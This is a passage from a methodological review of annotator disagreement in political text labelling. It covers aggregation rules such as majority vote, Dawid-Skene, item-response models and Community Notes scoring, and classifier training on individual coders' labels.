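where δ_ij is the lasting difference between coder i's reading of item j and the shared one. A coder who always reads sentence A as a fair complaint about a ruling has such a difference. A tired coder who overlooks the word "self-serving" has been affected by σ_ijt. Both affect one coder's label for one item, so a single round of coding cannot separate them. In a second round, δ_ij should recur and σ_ijt should not.

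To decide which version fits better, the framework predicts whether a judge will accept another coder's label:

log-odds that judge k accepts coder i's label for item j = constant + item_j + coder_i + judge_k + pair_ik

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of acceptance to the probability of rejection. Each of the other terms varies around zero, and its variance shows how much it matters.

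| Pattern | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Items vary far more than coders, judges or pairs | People find the same items difficult and otherwise behave alike, which favours a shared truth |
| Coders, judges and pairs vary far more than items | People apply different standards, and some pairs regularly accept each other's reasons, which favours individual truths |

For the 500 VariErr items, the variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for the coders who had given the labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* concludes that individual truths describe the task better. The figures only partly support this. Judges varied most, but items varied about four times as much as pairs, and the coders whose labels were being judged hardly varied. Judges may also have agreed on the right label but differed in how good a reason had to be before it "made sense". The article warns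 that two coders may accept each other's reasons because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

Two further models predict errors. The shared truth for each item was the label whose reasons received the most approval, and any other label counted as an error. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error, with an estimated error rate of about 35 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for unambiguous items. Sentence length and the number of words the two sentences shared made almost no difference.

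The ninefold figure is less impressive than it looks. An item counted as ambiguous if coders had accepted more than one of its labels, and such items are bound to have more labels that differ from the most approved one. The models also treat two definitions of error as two "trials", but these do not replace a second round of labelling.

When truth was defined separately for each coder, a label was an error if the coder later rejected the reason for it. The odds of error on ambiguous items were then about a third lower, and nearly all the measured variation was between coders. Coders seldom rejected their reasons for labels that others disputed. But there were only four coders, so one who withdrew many labels could produce much of the variation between coders.

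### What a political test would need

VariErr shows that the method can be carried out, but its task was logical inference, so it provides no evidence about whether disagreements over populism or hate speech reflect individual truths. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* calls for more coders, repeated labels and information about the coders themselves. A political study would need all three, with coders from each camp and a record of their relevant attitudes. For example, 20 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning coders could each label 200 sentences, then label 50 of them again at least two weeks later. That would take 10,000 labels, plus the coders' reasons.

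The team could then model the labels directly:

log-odds that coder i calls sentence j populist = constant + item_j + coder_i + camp gap_j + coder-by-item_ij

The item term measures how readily coders overall call the sentence populist, and the coder term measures how readily this coder uses the label. The camp gap is the difference between left and right coders on that sentence, and would be large for A and near zero for B. The coder-by-item term covers any other personal reading that a coder repeats in the second round. In this model, a large item variance means only that some sentences seem more populist than others, whereas in the VariErr model it meant that some items were harder to judge.

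The team could also run the study twice, with and without a detailed codebook, using different coders. If the gaps between camps are smaller with the codebook, its rules are limiting the effect of personal judgement. If the gaps remain, the coders' reasons may show whether a rule still requires them to decide something political, such as whether an elite really is corrupt.

### From diagnosis to action

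A coder's distance from the average is a poor reason to drop her. In the invented project, dropping all five right-leaning coders would raise alpha from 0.47 to 0.69, above the customary minimum, but the remaining labels would represent only one camp. Better reasons to drop a coder are that she contradicts herself, fails on items that coders in every camp find obvious, or gives reasons unrelated to the text.

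| Pattern | Action when a codebook defines the label | Action when the label records coders' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Many coders change their answers to the same items | Fix the codebook, or show more of the text | Show more of the text if readers would normally see it; otherwise keep the variation and report the uncertainty |
| Coders repeat their answers but cite different rules | Fix the codebook by adding the missing rule, then recode | Keep the variation, after checking that everyone understood the question |
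| One coder often contradicts herself or fails on obvious items | Retrain her; drop her labels if it continues | Check for carelessness or a misunderstanding; drop her labels only if the evidence is clear |
| One coder is consistent but says yes far more often than the rest | Retrain her on the boundary of the category | Keep her labels |
| The camps differ consistently on the same items | Fix any rule that asks for a political judgement; retrain coders who ignore the rules | Keep the variation and report each camp separately |
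| New coders split over the same items, and coders accept the reasons for both labels | Keep the variation, and allow both labels or report the split | Keep the variation |

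## Producing one label from divided coders

Some decisions need a single answer even when coders are divided. A platform either removes a post or leaves it up, and a team that counts populist sentences must either count sentence A or leave it out. Sentences A and B each received six yes votes from ten coders, but their labels depend on the rule for combining the votes.

| Rule | Sentence A | Sentence B | Assumption |
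|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | populist (0.60) | populist (0.60) | every coder's answer is equally good evidence |
| Yes from at least one coder | populist | populist | coders overlook cases more often than they imagine them |
| Weighting to a public that is 30% left and 70% right | not populist (0.44) | populist (0.60) | the label should represent that public |
| Majority in each camp | rejected (lowest share 0.20) | populist (lowest share 0.60) | a label needs the support of both camps |
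| Statistical model of coders' error rates | populist | populist | there is one true label, and coders err independently |
| Expert who defines populism as a set of ideas | populist | not populist | the definition settles the case |
| No label below 80% agreement | undecided | undecided | a wrong label does more harm than a missing one |

### Majority votes and lower thresholds

Majority voting works well when most coders are accurate and none is much better than the rest, as *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes. A team can check whether a narrow majority depends on who happened to be coding by repeatedly drawing ten coders at random from its own ten, allowing repeats, and recounting the votes. A and B would each keep a yes majority in only 63 per cent of the draws, while C would keep it in all of them.

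The Bundestag project counted a sentence as populist if at least one of its five coders did. This rule catches cases that most coders overlook, but it also keeps every coder's false alarms. If each coder wrongly marks 5 per cent of non-populist sentences, and these mistakes are independent, the rule will label 23 per cent of them populist (1 − 0.95⁵). If the share of sentences labelled populist keeps rising as more coders read each sentence, false alarms may be accumulating.

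### Estimating each coder's error rates

If a question has a right answer, accurate coders should count for more than careless ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate coders' accuracy without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records, which contain errors that nobody can check against the true answers.

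For yes-or-no labels, the model estimates each coder's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of truly populist sentences that the coder labels populist, and specificity is the share of other sentences that the coder labels not populist. The estimation starts with a guess about which sentences are populist, uses it to estimate the coders' accuracy, then uses their accuracy to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

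The vote shares give a first guess at the probability that each of the four invented sentences is populist: 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. These add up to 2.2 populist sentences and 1.8 others, so the estimated share of populist sentences is 2.2/4 = 0.55. A coder who accepted only C has a sensitivity of 1/2.2 = 0.45. Suppose the one right-leaning coder who accepted A also accepted B. The ten coders then fall into four groups.

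| Answers to A and B | Coders | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 3 left, 1 right | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| yes, no | 2 left | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| no, yes | 2 right | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| no, no | 2 right | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The next step is to calculate how likely A's ten votes would be if A were populist, and how likely if it were not:

P = 1.00⁴ × 0.73² × 0.27² × 0.55² = 0.0117

N = 0.44⁴ × 0.22² × 0.78² × 1.00² = 0.0012

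The new probability that A is populist is 0.55P/(0.55P + 0.45N) = 0.92. B also gets 0.92, because the two middle groups trade places. A second round raises both above 0.999, although four of the ten coders rejected each sentence.

Once A, B and C count as populist, the left-leaning coders have an average sensitivity of 87 per cent and the right-leaning coders 60 per cent. The model assumes that coders make mistakes independently, so it treats the left-leaning coders' unanimous vote on A as five separate pieces of evidence, even though those coders share political views. It also rates the more divided group as less reliable.

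A smaller camp can fare even worse. Suppose three left-leaning and seven right-leaning coders label 100 sentences. They all agree on 60, labelling 30 populist and 30 not populist. On the other 40, the left-leaning coders all say yes and the right-leaning coders all say no. Starting from the vote shares, the method adopts the right-leaning coders' answers and gives each left-leaning coder a specificity of 30/70, or 43 per cent, however carefully she applied her own standard. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels". Xu and Jurgens likewise note that models of this kind attribute disagreement to unreliable coders rather than ambiguous texts.

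Dawid and Skene's method helps when there is a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with twelve coders, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, the method recovered 94 per cent of the correct labels, and majority voting recovered 87 per cent. When mediocre coders replaced the two bad ones, the gap shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

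Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 coders, with 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority group that sometimes disagreed with it. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the groups differed on more items, Dawid and Skene's method, majority voting and three other methods still recovered the majority's view but increasingly missed the minority's.

A team can detect this problem in real data by comparing the estimated error rates of different camps. If nearly everyone in one camp has a high error rate, and their supposed errors fall on the same sentences, they are probably applying a different standard.

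### Strict and lenient coders

Some extensions also account for the difficulty of the item. One is GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). It sets the probability of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the coder's ability and β is how easy the item is. GLAD still assumes that each item has one correct label.

Item-response models come from educational testing. In the form that suits contested concepts, they place each text on a scale and estimate how much it takes for each coder to say yes. The simplest version is

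log-odds that coder i calls sentence j populist = θ_j − s_i

where θ_j is how populist the sentence is and s_i is the coder's severity. For a sentence at θ = 1, a lenient coder with a severity of −1 says yes with a probability of 0.88, and a strict coder with a severity of 2 does so with a probability of 0.27. They can disagree without either making a mistake, because they draw the line in different places.

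The Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley, used such a model to build a hate speech scale. Coders answered ten questions about each comment, including whether it was disrespectful, dehumanised a group or called for violence. The model combines the answers into one score, taking into account that coders say yes more readily to some questions than others. It also estimates how severe each coder is, so that a comment's score depends less on who read it.

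Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that rates political systems around the world, applies a related model to experts' ratings. It usually aims for at least five experts per question for each country, and many questions use ordered scales. Two experts may agree about a country's press but differ over where "somewhat free" ends and "mostly free" begins. V-Dem estimates where each expert draws these boundaries and how reliable each expert is, and it publishes a range of uncertainty with each score.

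Most of the experts rate only one country, so low ratings could mean either that the country is undemocratic or that its experts are strict. V-Dem therefore has some experts rate several countries and asks experts to rate descriptions of invented ones, which helps put the ratings on a common scale. Like Dawid and Skene's error rates, the reliability estimates may give less weight to an expert who notices something the others miss.

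Correcting for severity works if a strict coder is equally strict about every text. In the invented example, the right-leaning coders are stricter about A but not about B. The simple model cannot represent this difference, and it gives A and B the same score because each has six yes votes from the same ten coders. The team can detect the problem by comparing the model's predictions with each camp's votes, since the model would predict too many yes votes from the right on A and too few on B.

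### Correcting for the mix of coders

Coders' gender and politics can affect their labels. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* considers three remedies: adjusting labels for the coder's identity, weighting them to match a target population, and modelling subgroups.

Adjustment is useful when different sentences have different mixes of coders. In the invented example, left-leaning coders say yes 65 per cent of the time and right-leaning coders 45 per cent, a gap of 20 points. Suppose four left-leaning coders and one right-leaning coder label a sentence. Left-leaning coders then supply 80 per cent of the answers instead of 50, so the team would subtract 0.3 × 20 = 6 points from the share of yes votes.

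For sentence A, such a team would on average produce a share of 0.84. The adjustment lowers this to 0.78, still far above the 0.60 of a balanced team. For sentence B, the adjustment would lower a correct share of 0.60 to 0.54. An average correction is accurate only if the camps differ by about the same amount on every sentence. If large gaps remain on some sentences after adjustment, that condition does not hold.

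Weighting replaces the coders' political mix with that of the public. If 30 per cent of the public is left-leaning and 70 per cent right-leaning, the shares are

A: 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

B: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.60

A loses its majority whenever the left makes up less than 37.5 per cent of the public, while B keeps its majority under any weights. But weighting gives a few people more influence, since each right-leaning coder now contributes 14 percentage points to the result and each left-leaning coder six. If one more right-leaning coder had accepted A, its share would have been 0.58 and its label would have changed back. A team can look for labels that change this easily by leaving out one coder at a time and trying slightly different weights. Weighting also assumes that the coders resemble other people in their camp, which no choice of weights can guarantee.

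Subgroup models estimate a separate label for each group. In Ivey and colleagues' NUTMEG model, a coder has some probability of giving her group's true label, and otherwise picks a label at random, favouring some labels out of habit. In their simulations, NUTMEG recovered the views of both groups, but it was less accurate for the minority because some items had too few minority coders. The simulations favoured NUTMEG because the data followed its assumption that each group has one true label for each item.

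With enough data, NUTMEG should label A as populist for the left and not populist for the right. Someone who needs a single label still has to choose between the two or weight them. For B, the model would treat the two coders in each camp who said no as mistaken, although they may have had good reason to read an ambiguous sentence differently. A second round of labelling would help to show whether they made a mistake or read the sentence differently.

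### Requiring agreement across camps

Another rule accepts a label only if a majority of coders in each political camp chooses it. This suits decisions that both sides have to accept, such as which posts a platform should label as misleading. It is poorly suited to measuring populism with a codebook. A text that meets the codebook's definition still meets it when one camp objects, and under this rule a party whose populism only its opponents recognise would score zero.

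The rule also favours the default answer. If the label "populist" requires support from both camps and everything else counts as "not populist", A is labelled "not populist" even though only one camp holds that view. A fairer version would leave A undecided.

The rule is also unreliable when camps are small. If 60 per cent of each camp would call a sentence populist, groups of five coders from each camp will both produce a majority for that label only 47 per cent of the time. A team should also record how often each camp blocks a label. If one camp blocks the label mostly on sentences from its own party, it may be protecting its politicians.

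### How Community Notes scores approval

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, looks for agreement across viewpoints without asking users about their politics. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Until February 2022, X (then Twitter) published a note if at least 84 per cent of its raters found it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, describe the method that replaced this rule. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

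r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the user's leniency, and i_n is the note's own helpfulness. f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive if the user and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The technique is called matrix factorisation because it represents a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each row and column.

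A computer chooses the numbers that minimise, over all ratings,

Σ [(r_un − r̂_un)² + 0.15(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²)]

The first part is the prediction error, and the rest penalises large parameter values. The penalty is five times heavier for the i terms and μ than for viewpoints, so the fit attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible, and only the remainder counts towards the note's score, i_n. The original version labels a note helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

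Without the penalties, the equation fits each camp's average in the invented votes exactly, for example with μ = 0.55, a leniency of 0.10 for the left and −0.10 for the right, and viewpoints of 1 and −1.

| Sentence | Approval left after viewpoint (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | undecided |
| B | 0.05 | −0.10 | undecided |
| C | 0.45 | −0.10 | accepted |
| D | −0.55 | −0.10 | rejected |

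A and B get the same credit because i_n measures approval at the middle of the viewpoint scale, not in the less favourable camp. The correction matters more when most of the coders lean the same way. If nine left-leaning coders and one right-leaning coder had rated A, its average approval would be 0.92, enough to pass the old 84 per cent rule. But if the model had already learned those coders' viewpoints from other sentences, A's credit would still be about 0.05 on average.

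### Evidence on Community Notes

Wojcik and colleagues compared the rules in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by the old rule. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the researchers used this survey to choose it from several candidates. In a later survey, which included some lower-scoring notes, the reduction was about 26 per cent.

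*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after the change. The new method decided the status of fewer notes. Independent evaluators scored a sample of 80 notes from each period. The average score was higher after the change (28.8, up from 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant at that sample size.

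Raters' estimated viewpoints also became less sharply divided, and Bertani and colleagues suggest that the new incentives may have encouraged people to look beyond their own side. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable about a later change. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual outcomes. Among 1,202 people who rated notes before and after this change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues believe that raters with minority views began to anticipate the majority's verdict.

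Neither study can rule out the effects of other changes on the platform, and ratings alone don't show whether people changed their minds or only the answers they gave. A coding project can avoid this uncertainty by never making coders' pay or continued work depend on whether they agree with the final label.

The model's single viewpoint scale is another weakness. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second scale improved its predictions. They interpret the first scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. They also compared heavily rated notes that hardly divided raters on the first scale. X published 71.5 per cent of the notes in this group that divided raters least on the second scale, and 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. Some notes may have gone unpublished because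 they were less helpful. Sentence A attacks judges, so the finding suggests checking agreement between people who trust the courts and people who don't, as well as between left and right.

Requiring broad agreement leaves many notes unpublished, especially on divisive subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 10.85 per cent of notes overall, 27.2 per cent of those on scams and 6.7 per cent of those on immigration. According to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1 per cent of the false claims it identified about the 2026 midterm elections. This figure includes claims for which nobody wrote a note, so it does not measure the effect of the scoring rule alone.

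Community Notes is still expanding. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI writer, developed by the Community Notes team, wrote 52 per cent of the notes shown on X in June 2026, although users' ratings still decided which notes appeared. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. Meta began testing its version in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries in September 2026 (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered only 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

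### Expert decisions and undecided cases

A team can also ask an expert to settle disputes, which is called adjudication. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes manual tie-breaking, in which someone decides only the items without a majority, from manual curation, in which someone inspects and corrects items more generally. A and B each have a majority of six out of ten votes, so they would never reach a tie-breaker. A team that wants an expert to review contested sentences should therefore select those with narrow votes.

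An expert who follows a codebook may overrule most of the coders, as would happen with sentence B if the codebook defined populism as a set of ideas. Adjudication works best when coders agree on a definition but disagree about how to apply it. When coders report their own opinions, an expert has no grounds for correcting them.

The main danger is that the expert will decide hard cases according to their own politics. To check, the team can have two experts with different politics decide the same sentences without seeing the votes or the party's name. If the two often disagree, or if one of them overrules one camp of coders much more often than the other camp, the codebook leaves political judgements to the expert. Experts should cite the rule behind each decision, so that the team can add missing rules to the codebook and apply them to similar sentences.

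When neither the coders nor the codebook can settle a case, the team can leave it undecided, but it should not drop undecided sentences from the total without saying so. If the four invented sentences came from one party and A and B were undecided, dropping them would leave one populist sentence out of two, or 50 per cent. Counting both as not populist gives 25 per cent and counting both as populist gives 75 per cent, so the team should report that range. It should also compare the share of undecided sentences across parties, because a party that speaks ambiguously, or divides coders politically, will lose more of its sentences than its rivals.

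## Training models on individual coders' labels

A team that doesn't need a single label per text can train its classifier on the individual coders' labels. The simplest methods use only the share of coders who chose each label for a text, while the most detailed ones model how each coder labels texts.

### Repeated labels and label distributions

A text classifier usually has two parts. The encoder, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The output layer turns these numbers into q, the probability that the sentence is populist. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label.

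With majority labels, the loss for sentence A is −log q. It keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a sentence that four of the ten coders rejected. With repeated labels, the sentence appears in the training data once for each label it received, and its total loss is

−6 log q − 4 log(1 − q)

This is lowest where its derivative, −6/q + 4/(1 − q), equals zero, which gives q = 0.6.

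With soft labels, the sentence appears once, and the loss uses the vote shares:

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

Training on repeated labels and training on soft labels have the same minimum, but they weight texts differently. With repeated labels, a text that ten coders labelled counts ten times as much as a text with one label. With soft labels the two texts count equally, although a share based on one answer is much less reliable. Both methods produce a predicted share of yes votes, and neither requires a record of who gave which label. Both would therefore train the model towards 60 per cent on both A and B.

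*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets covering hate speech about Brexit, offensive language, Arabic misogyny, moral sentiments, logical inference and legal problems. Repeated labels and soft labels each did better than majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, language model and score.

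Four of the six scores measured how well a model matched the label distribution, which models trained on majority labels are not trained to do. The other two scores treated the majority label as correct. Even on those two, training on repeated labels did better than training on majority labels in 19 of the 26 comparisons, and training on soft labels did better than training on majority labels in 18.

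Majority labels did at least as well as repeated labels on five of the six scores for the Arabic dataset, which had only about 1,000 texts with three labels each. With the largest language model in the study, repeated labels worked better than soft labels on the Brexit and logical inference data, even when the model trained longer on soft labels. Repeated labels can require much more computation, though. The inference data had 100 labels per text, so the training set became 100 times larger.

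More elaborate methods rarely did better. One trained the model only on the label it rated most probable for each text, so dissenting labels may have no effect. This method did worse than training on majority labels for the Arabic and inference data.

### One output for each coder

A model that must give the same answer for everyone can match at most six of the ten labels on sentence A. If it is given each coder's camp, it can answer yes for the left-leaning coders and no for the right-leaning ones, which matches nine. On sentence B, most coders in both camps said yes, so this information doesn't help and the model still matches six.

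Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, went further and gave every coder a separate output layer on top of a shared encoder. The loss adds up the errors for all the labels that exist:

L = Σ_i Σ_(j ∈ A_i) −log p_j(y_ij)

Here A_i is the set of coders who labelled text i, y_ij is coder j's label, and p_j(y_ij) is the probability that coder j's output layer gave to that label. Coders who skipped a text do not affect its loss. The encoder learns from everyone's labels, while each output layer learns from one coder's. For a new text, the model predicts every coder's label, and a team can report the predictions separately, calculate the share for each label or take a majority vote.

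The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen coders had labelled the posts as hateful or not, averaging about 4,800 labels each. Davani and colleagues scored the models by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 100 for perfect predictions.

| Model | F1 for predicting the majority label | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
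| A completely separate model for each coder | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared encoder with one output per coder | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Taking the vote after training predicted the majority label better than taking it before, because it produced fewer false alarms. When the model with separate outputs labelled a post hateful, it was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the majority-label model. But it found only 60 per cent of the hateful posts, while the majority-label model found 69 per cent. A platform might prefer the simpler majority-label model if missing hateful posts is a bigger problem for it than false alarms.

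The method needs many labels from each coder. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, it did better than training on majority labels for two emotions and worse for four. Of the 82 coders, 29 had given fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had never used a particular emotion label, so the model had no positive examples of that emotion from them. After Davani and colleagues dropped the coders with few labels, the method did better on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

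### Placing coders on a scale

Separate outputs are impractical for thousands of coders with 20 labels each. An alternative is to represent each coder by a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and use one output layer for everyone. Xu and Jurgens write the prediction as

p(y_ij) = softmax(φ(h_i, e_j))

where h_i represents the text, e_j represents the coder, φ is a function that the model learns, and softmax turns its results into probabilities. The loss is again the cross-entropy over all existing labels. In a simple yes-or-no version with one number per coder, the model could be

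log-odds that coder j calls sentence i populist = a_i + c_j + b_i e_j

where a_i is how populist the sentence seems in general, c_j is the coder's leniency, e_j is her position on a scale of viewpoints, and b_i is how strongly the sentence divides people along that scale. The equation resembles the one behind Community Notes, but here the model calculates a_i and b_i from the words, so it can make predictions about sentences that nobody has rated. A well-trained model would give sentence A a large b_i, and sentence B one near zero.

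Researchers can also use a coder's history by putting some of her past labels in a large language model's prompt and asking the model to predict her next one. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, did this for a competition on learning from disagreement and finished second. They also combined the predictions for individual coders into label distributions, which were competitive with those of other teams.

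*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. None of the four datasets was political. The table shows the errors in predicting individual coders' labels. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which coders rated on scales, it gives the average error as a percentage of the scale's range.

| Task | Coders | Labels per coder | Error when always predicting the most frequent label | Error of the best system |
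|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, in nine languages | 506 | about 190 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | about 40 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| Logical inference | 4 | about 480 | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 500 | 36.2% | 8.0% |

The largest gains came on the two datasets in which the same four people labelled every text. Those coders also explained their labels in writing, and the top three systems used the explanations, so information about who the coder was accounts for only part of the gains. On irony detection, only the winning system did significantly better than always predicting the most frequent label.

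The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model that its developers trained first on more than 40 other datasets in which coders disagreed, then on the competition data. Its prompt included as many of a coder's past labels as would fit. By removing different kinds of information, the developers found that past labels produced large gains and coders' demographics almost none.

Predicting the label distribution may not require any information about coders. On irony, Opt-ICL's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for always predicting the most frequent distribution. A system that ignored the coders' identities did about as well as Opt-ICL. It averaged several models and also trained on reworded and translated versions of the original texts.

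### Grouping coders who agree

Clustering coders is a compromise between training a model with one output per coder and training one with a single output for everybody. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate the agreement of each pair of coders on the texts that both labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa. They treat 1 minus kappa as the distance between the two coders and use a standard algorithm to group coders who are close together. In a dataset of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, 11 coders formed groups of three, three and five.

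The majority in each group then supplies that group's label, and the model has one output per group. Its loss is

L = Σ_i Σ_c −log p_c(m_ic)

where m_ic is the label that group c gave to text i. The method needs coder identifiers and enough shared texts to compare coders, but no information about their backgrounds.

Belay and colleagues report that clustering was significantly better at predicting labels than majority voting or modelling each coder, on 40 datasets in 18 languages covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. But they scored the predictions against majority labels, so the experiments do not show that the model represents minority views better.

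The groups may also have nothing to do with politics. Two coders can agree because they share an ideology, say yes equally often or click carelessly in the same way. The number of groups comes from the smallest number of labels any text received, often three, not from the number of viewpoints. With only the four invented sentences, differences over B would affect the grouping as much as differences over A. A team should therefore compare the groups with what it knows about the coders before calling the groups perspectives.

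### Choosing a panel of simulated coders

A model that predicts individual coders' answers can also predict how a different set of coders would have voted. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which the user specifies a panel's makeup, for example six liberals and six conservatives. The program draws coders who fit the description, predicts each one's answer, and combines the answers into a verdict. It repeats this many times and reports the median verdict and how often the panels differed.

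The model combines representations of the text, the individual coder and the groups the coder belongs to. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 social media comments. Five coders had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and most of the 17,280 coders had rated about 20 comments. The loss was the mean squared error, the average of (r_ij − r̂_ij)², where r_ij is coder j's rating of comment i and r̂_ij is the prediction.

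The predictions for the individual panel members were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined ratings. The method also predicted the combined ratings better, with an average error of 0.27 compared with 0.41.

Suppose the invented dataset had many more coders, who answered in the same proportions as the original ten. If the model predicted their answers correctly, panels of 12 would return these verdicts:

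| Panel | Panels with a yes majority on A | Panels with a yes majority on B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 left-leaning, 6 right-leaning | 74% | 67% |
| 4 left-leaning, 8 right-leaning | 20% | 67% |

The composition of the panel determines the verdict on A but not on B. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose panels for judging toxicity. The share of non-White people on the moderators' panels was 2.9 times their share in the dataset, and using these panels changed 14 per cent of the classifications. This shows that the choice of coders matters, but not that the new classifications were better.

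### Predicting which texts will divide coders

A team that only needs to know which texts are contentious, for example to send them to a human reviewer, can train a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly. One measure of disagreement is the variance of a text's labels, p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes votes. It is 0.24 for A and B, close to the maximum of 0.25, and 0 for C and D. A suitable loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual variance.

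On the Gab posts, such a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the coders' actual disagreement. Davani and colleagues got similar correlations from the spread of their model's predictions for the 18 coders. Both approaches tracked disagreement better than the usual confidence estimates of a model trained on majority labels.

The spread also helped identify likely mistakes, averaging 0.170 when the model predicted the majority label wrongly and 0.049 when it was right. But a disagreement score does not show which coders disagree, so it cannot distinguish A from B. It also requires several labels per text, because the variance of a single label is always zero.

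### Whether demographics help

Jury learning uses coders' demographic groups as well as their individual histories, but researchers dispute whether the groups add anything. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on toxicity labels from 5,002 people, who each gave about 22. They started with a model that had one output per coder, then added a layer for each demographic group. For comparison, they assigned coders to groups at random.

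| Coders | F1 without group layers | F1 with real groups | F1 with random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

These differences were not statistically significant, and neither were those for groups based on age, education and sexual orientation. Orlikowski and colleagues explain the result with the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Women may on average rate a comment as more toxic than men do, but knowing that a coder is a woman does little to help predict her rating, especially if the model has already learned from her own labels.

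A later study, *Beyond Demographics* by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), used a much larger language model and 147,297 labels from 2,614 people on five tasks, including offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. Along with each text, the model received the coder's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a number identifying the coder, both, or neither. Demographics improved the predictions, but the number alone improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference.

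When Orlikowski and colleagues tested the model on people whose labels it had never seen, neither demographics nor identifiers helped. They then compared coders who had a unique combination of traits with coders who had a common one, and found that demographics helped mainly with the unique combinations. If only one coder in a dataset is an Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number does, so the model can learn her habits without learning anything about such women in general.

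In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion. They argue that the 2023 experiment gave each coder a separate output but had too few labels per person to train it. Their model represents each coder by a full profile that includes education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality. They add a second loss to the cross-entropy, which moves the representations of two coders' profiles closer together if they gave a text the same label and further apart if they gave it different labels.

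| Model | F1 on hate speech | F1 on toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| One output per coder | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and coder's profile | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Text and profile, with the second loss | 0.725 | 0.645 |

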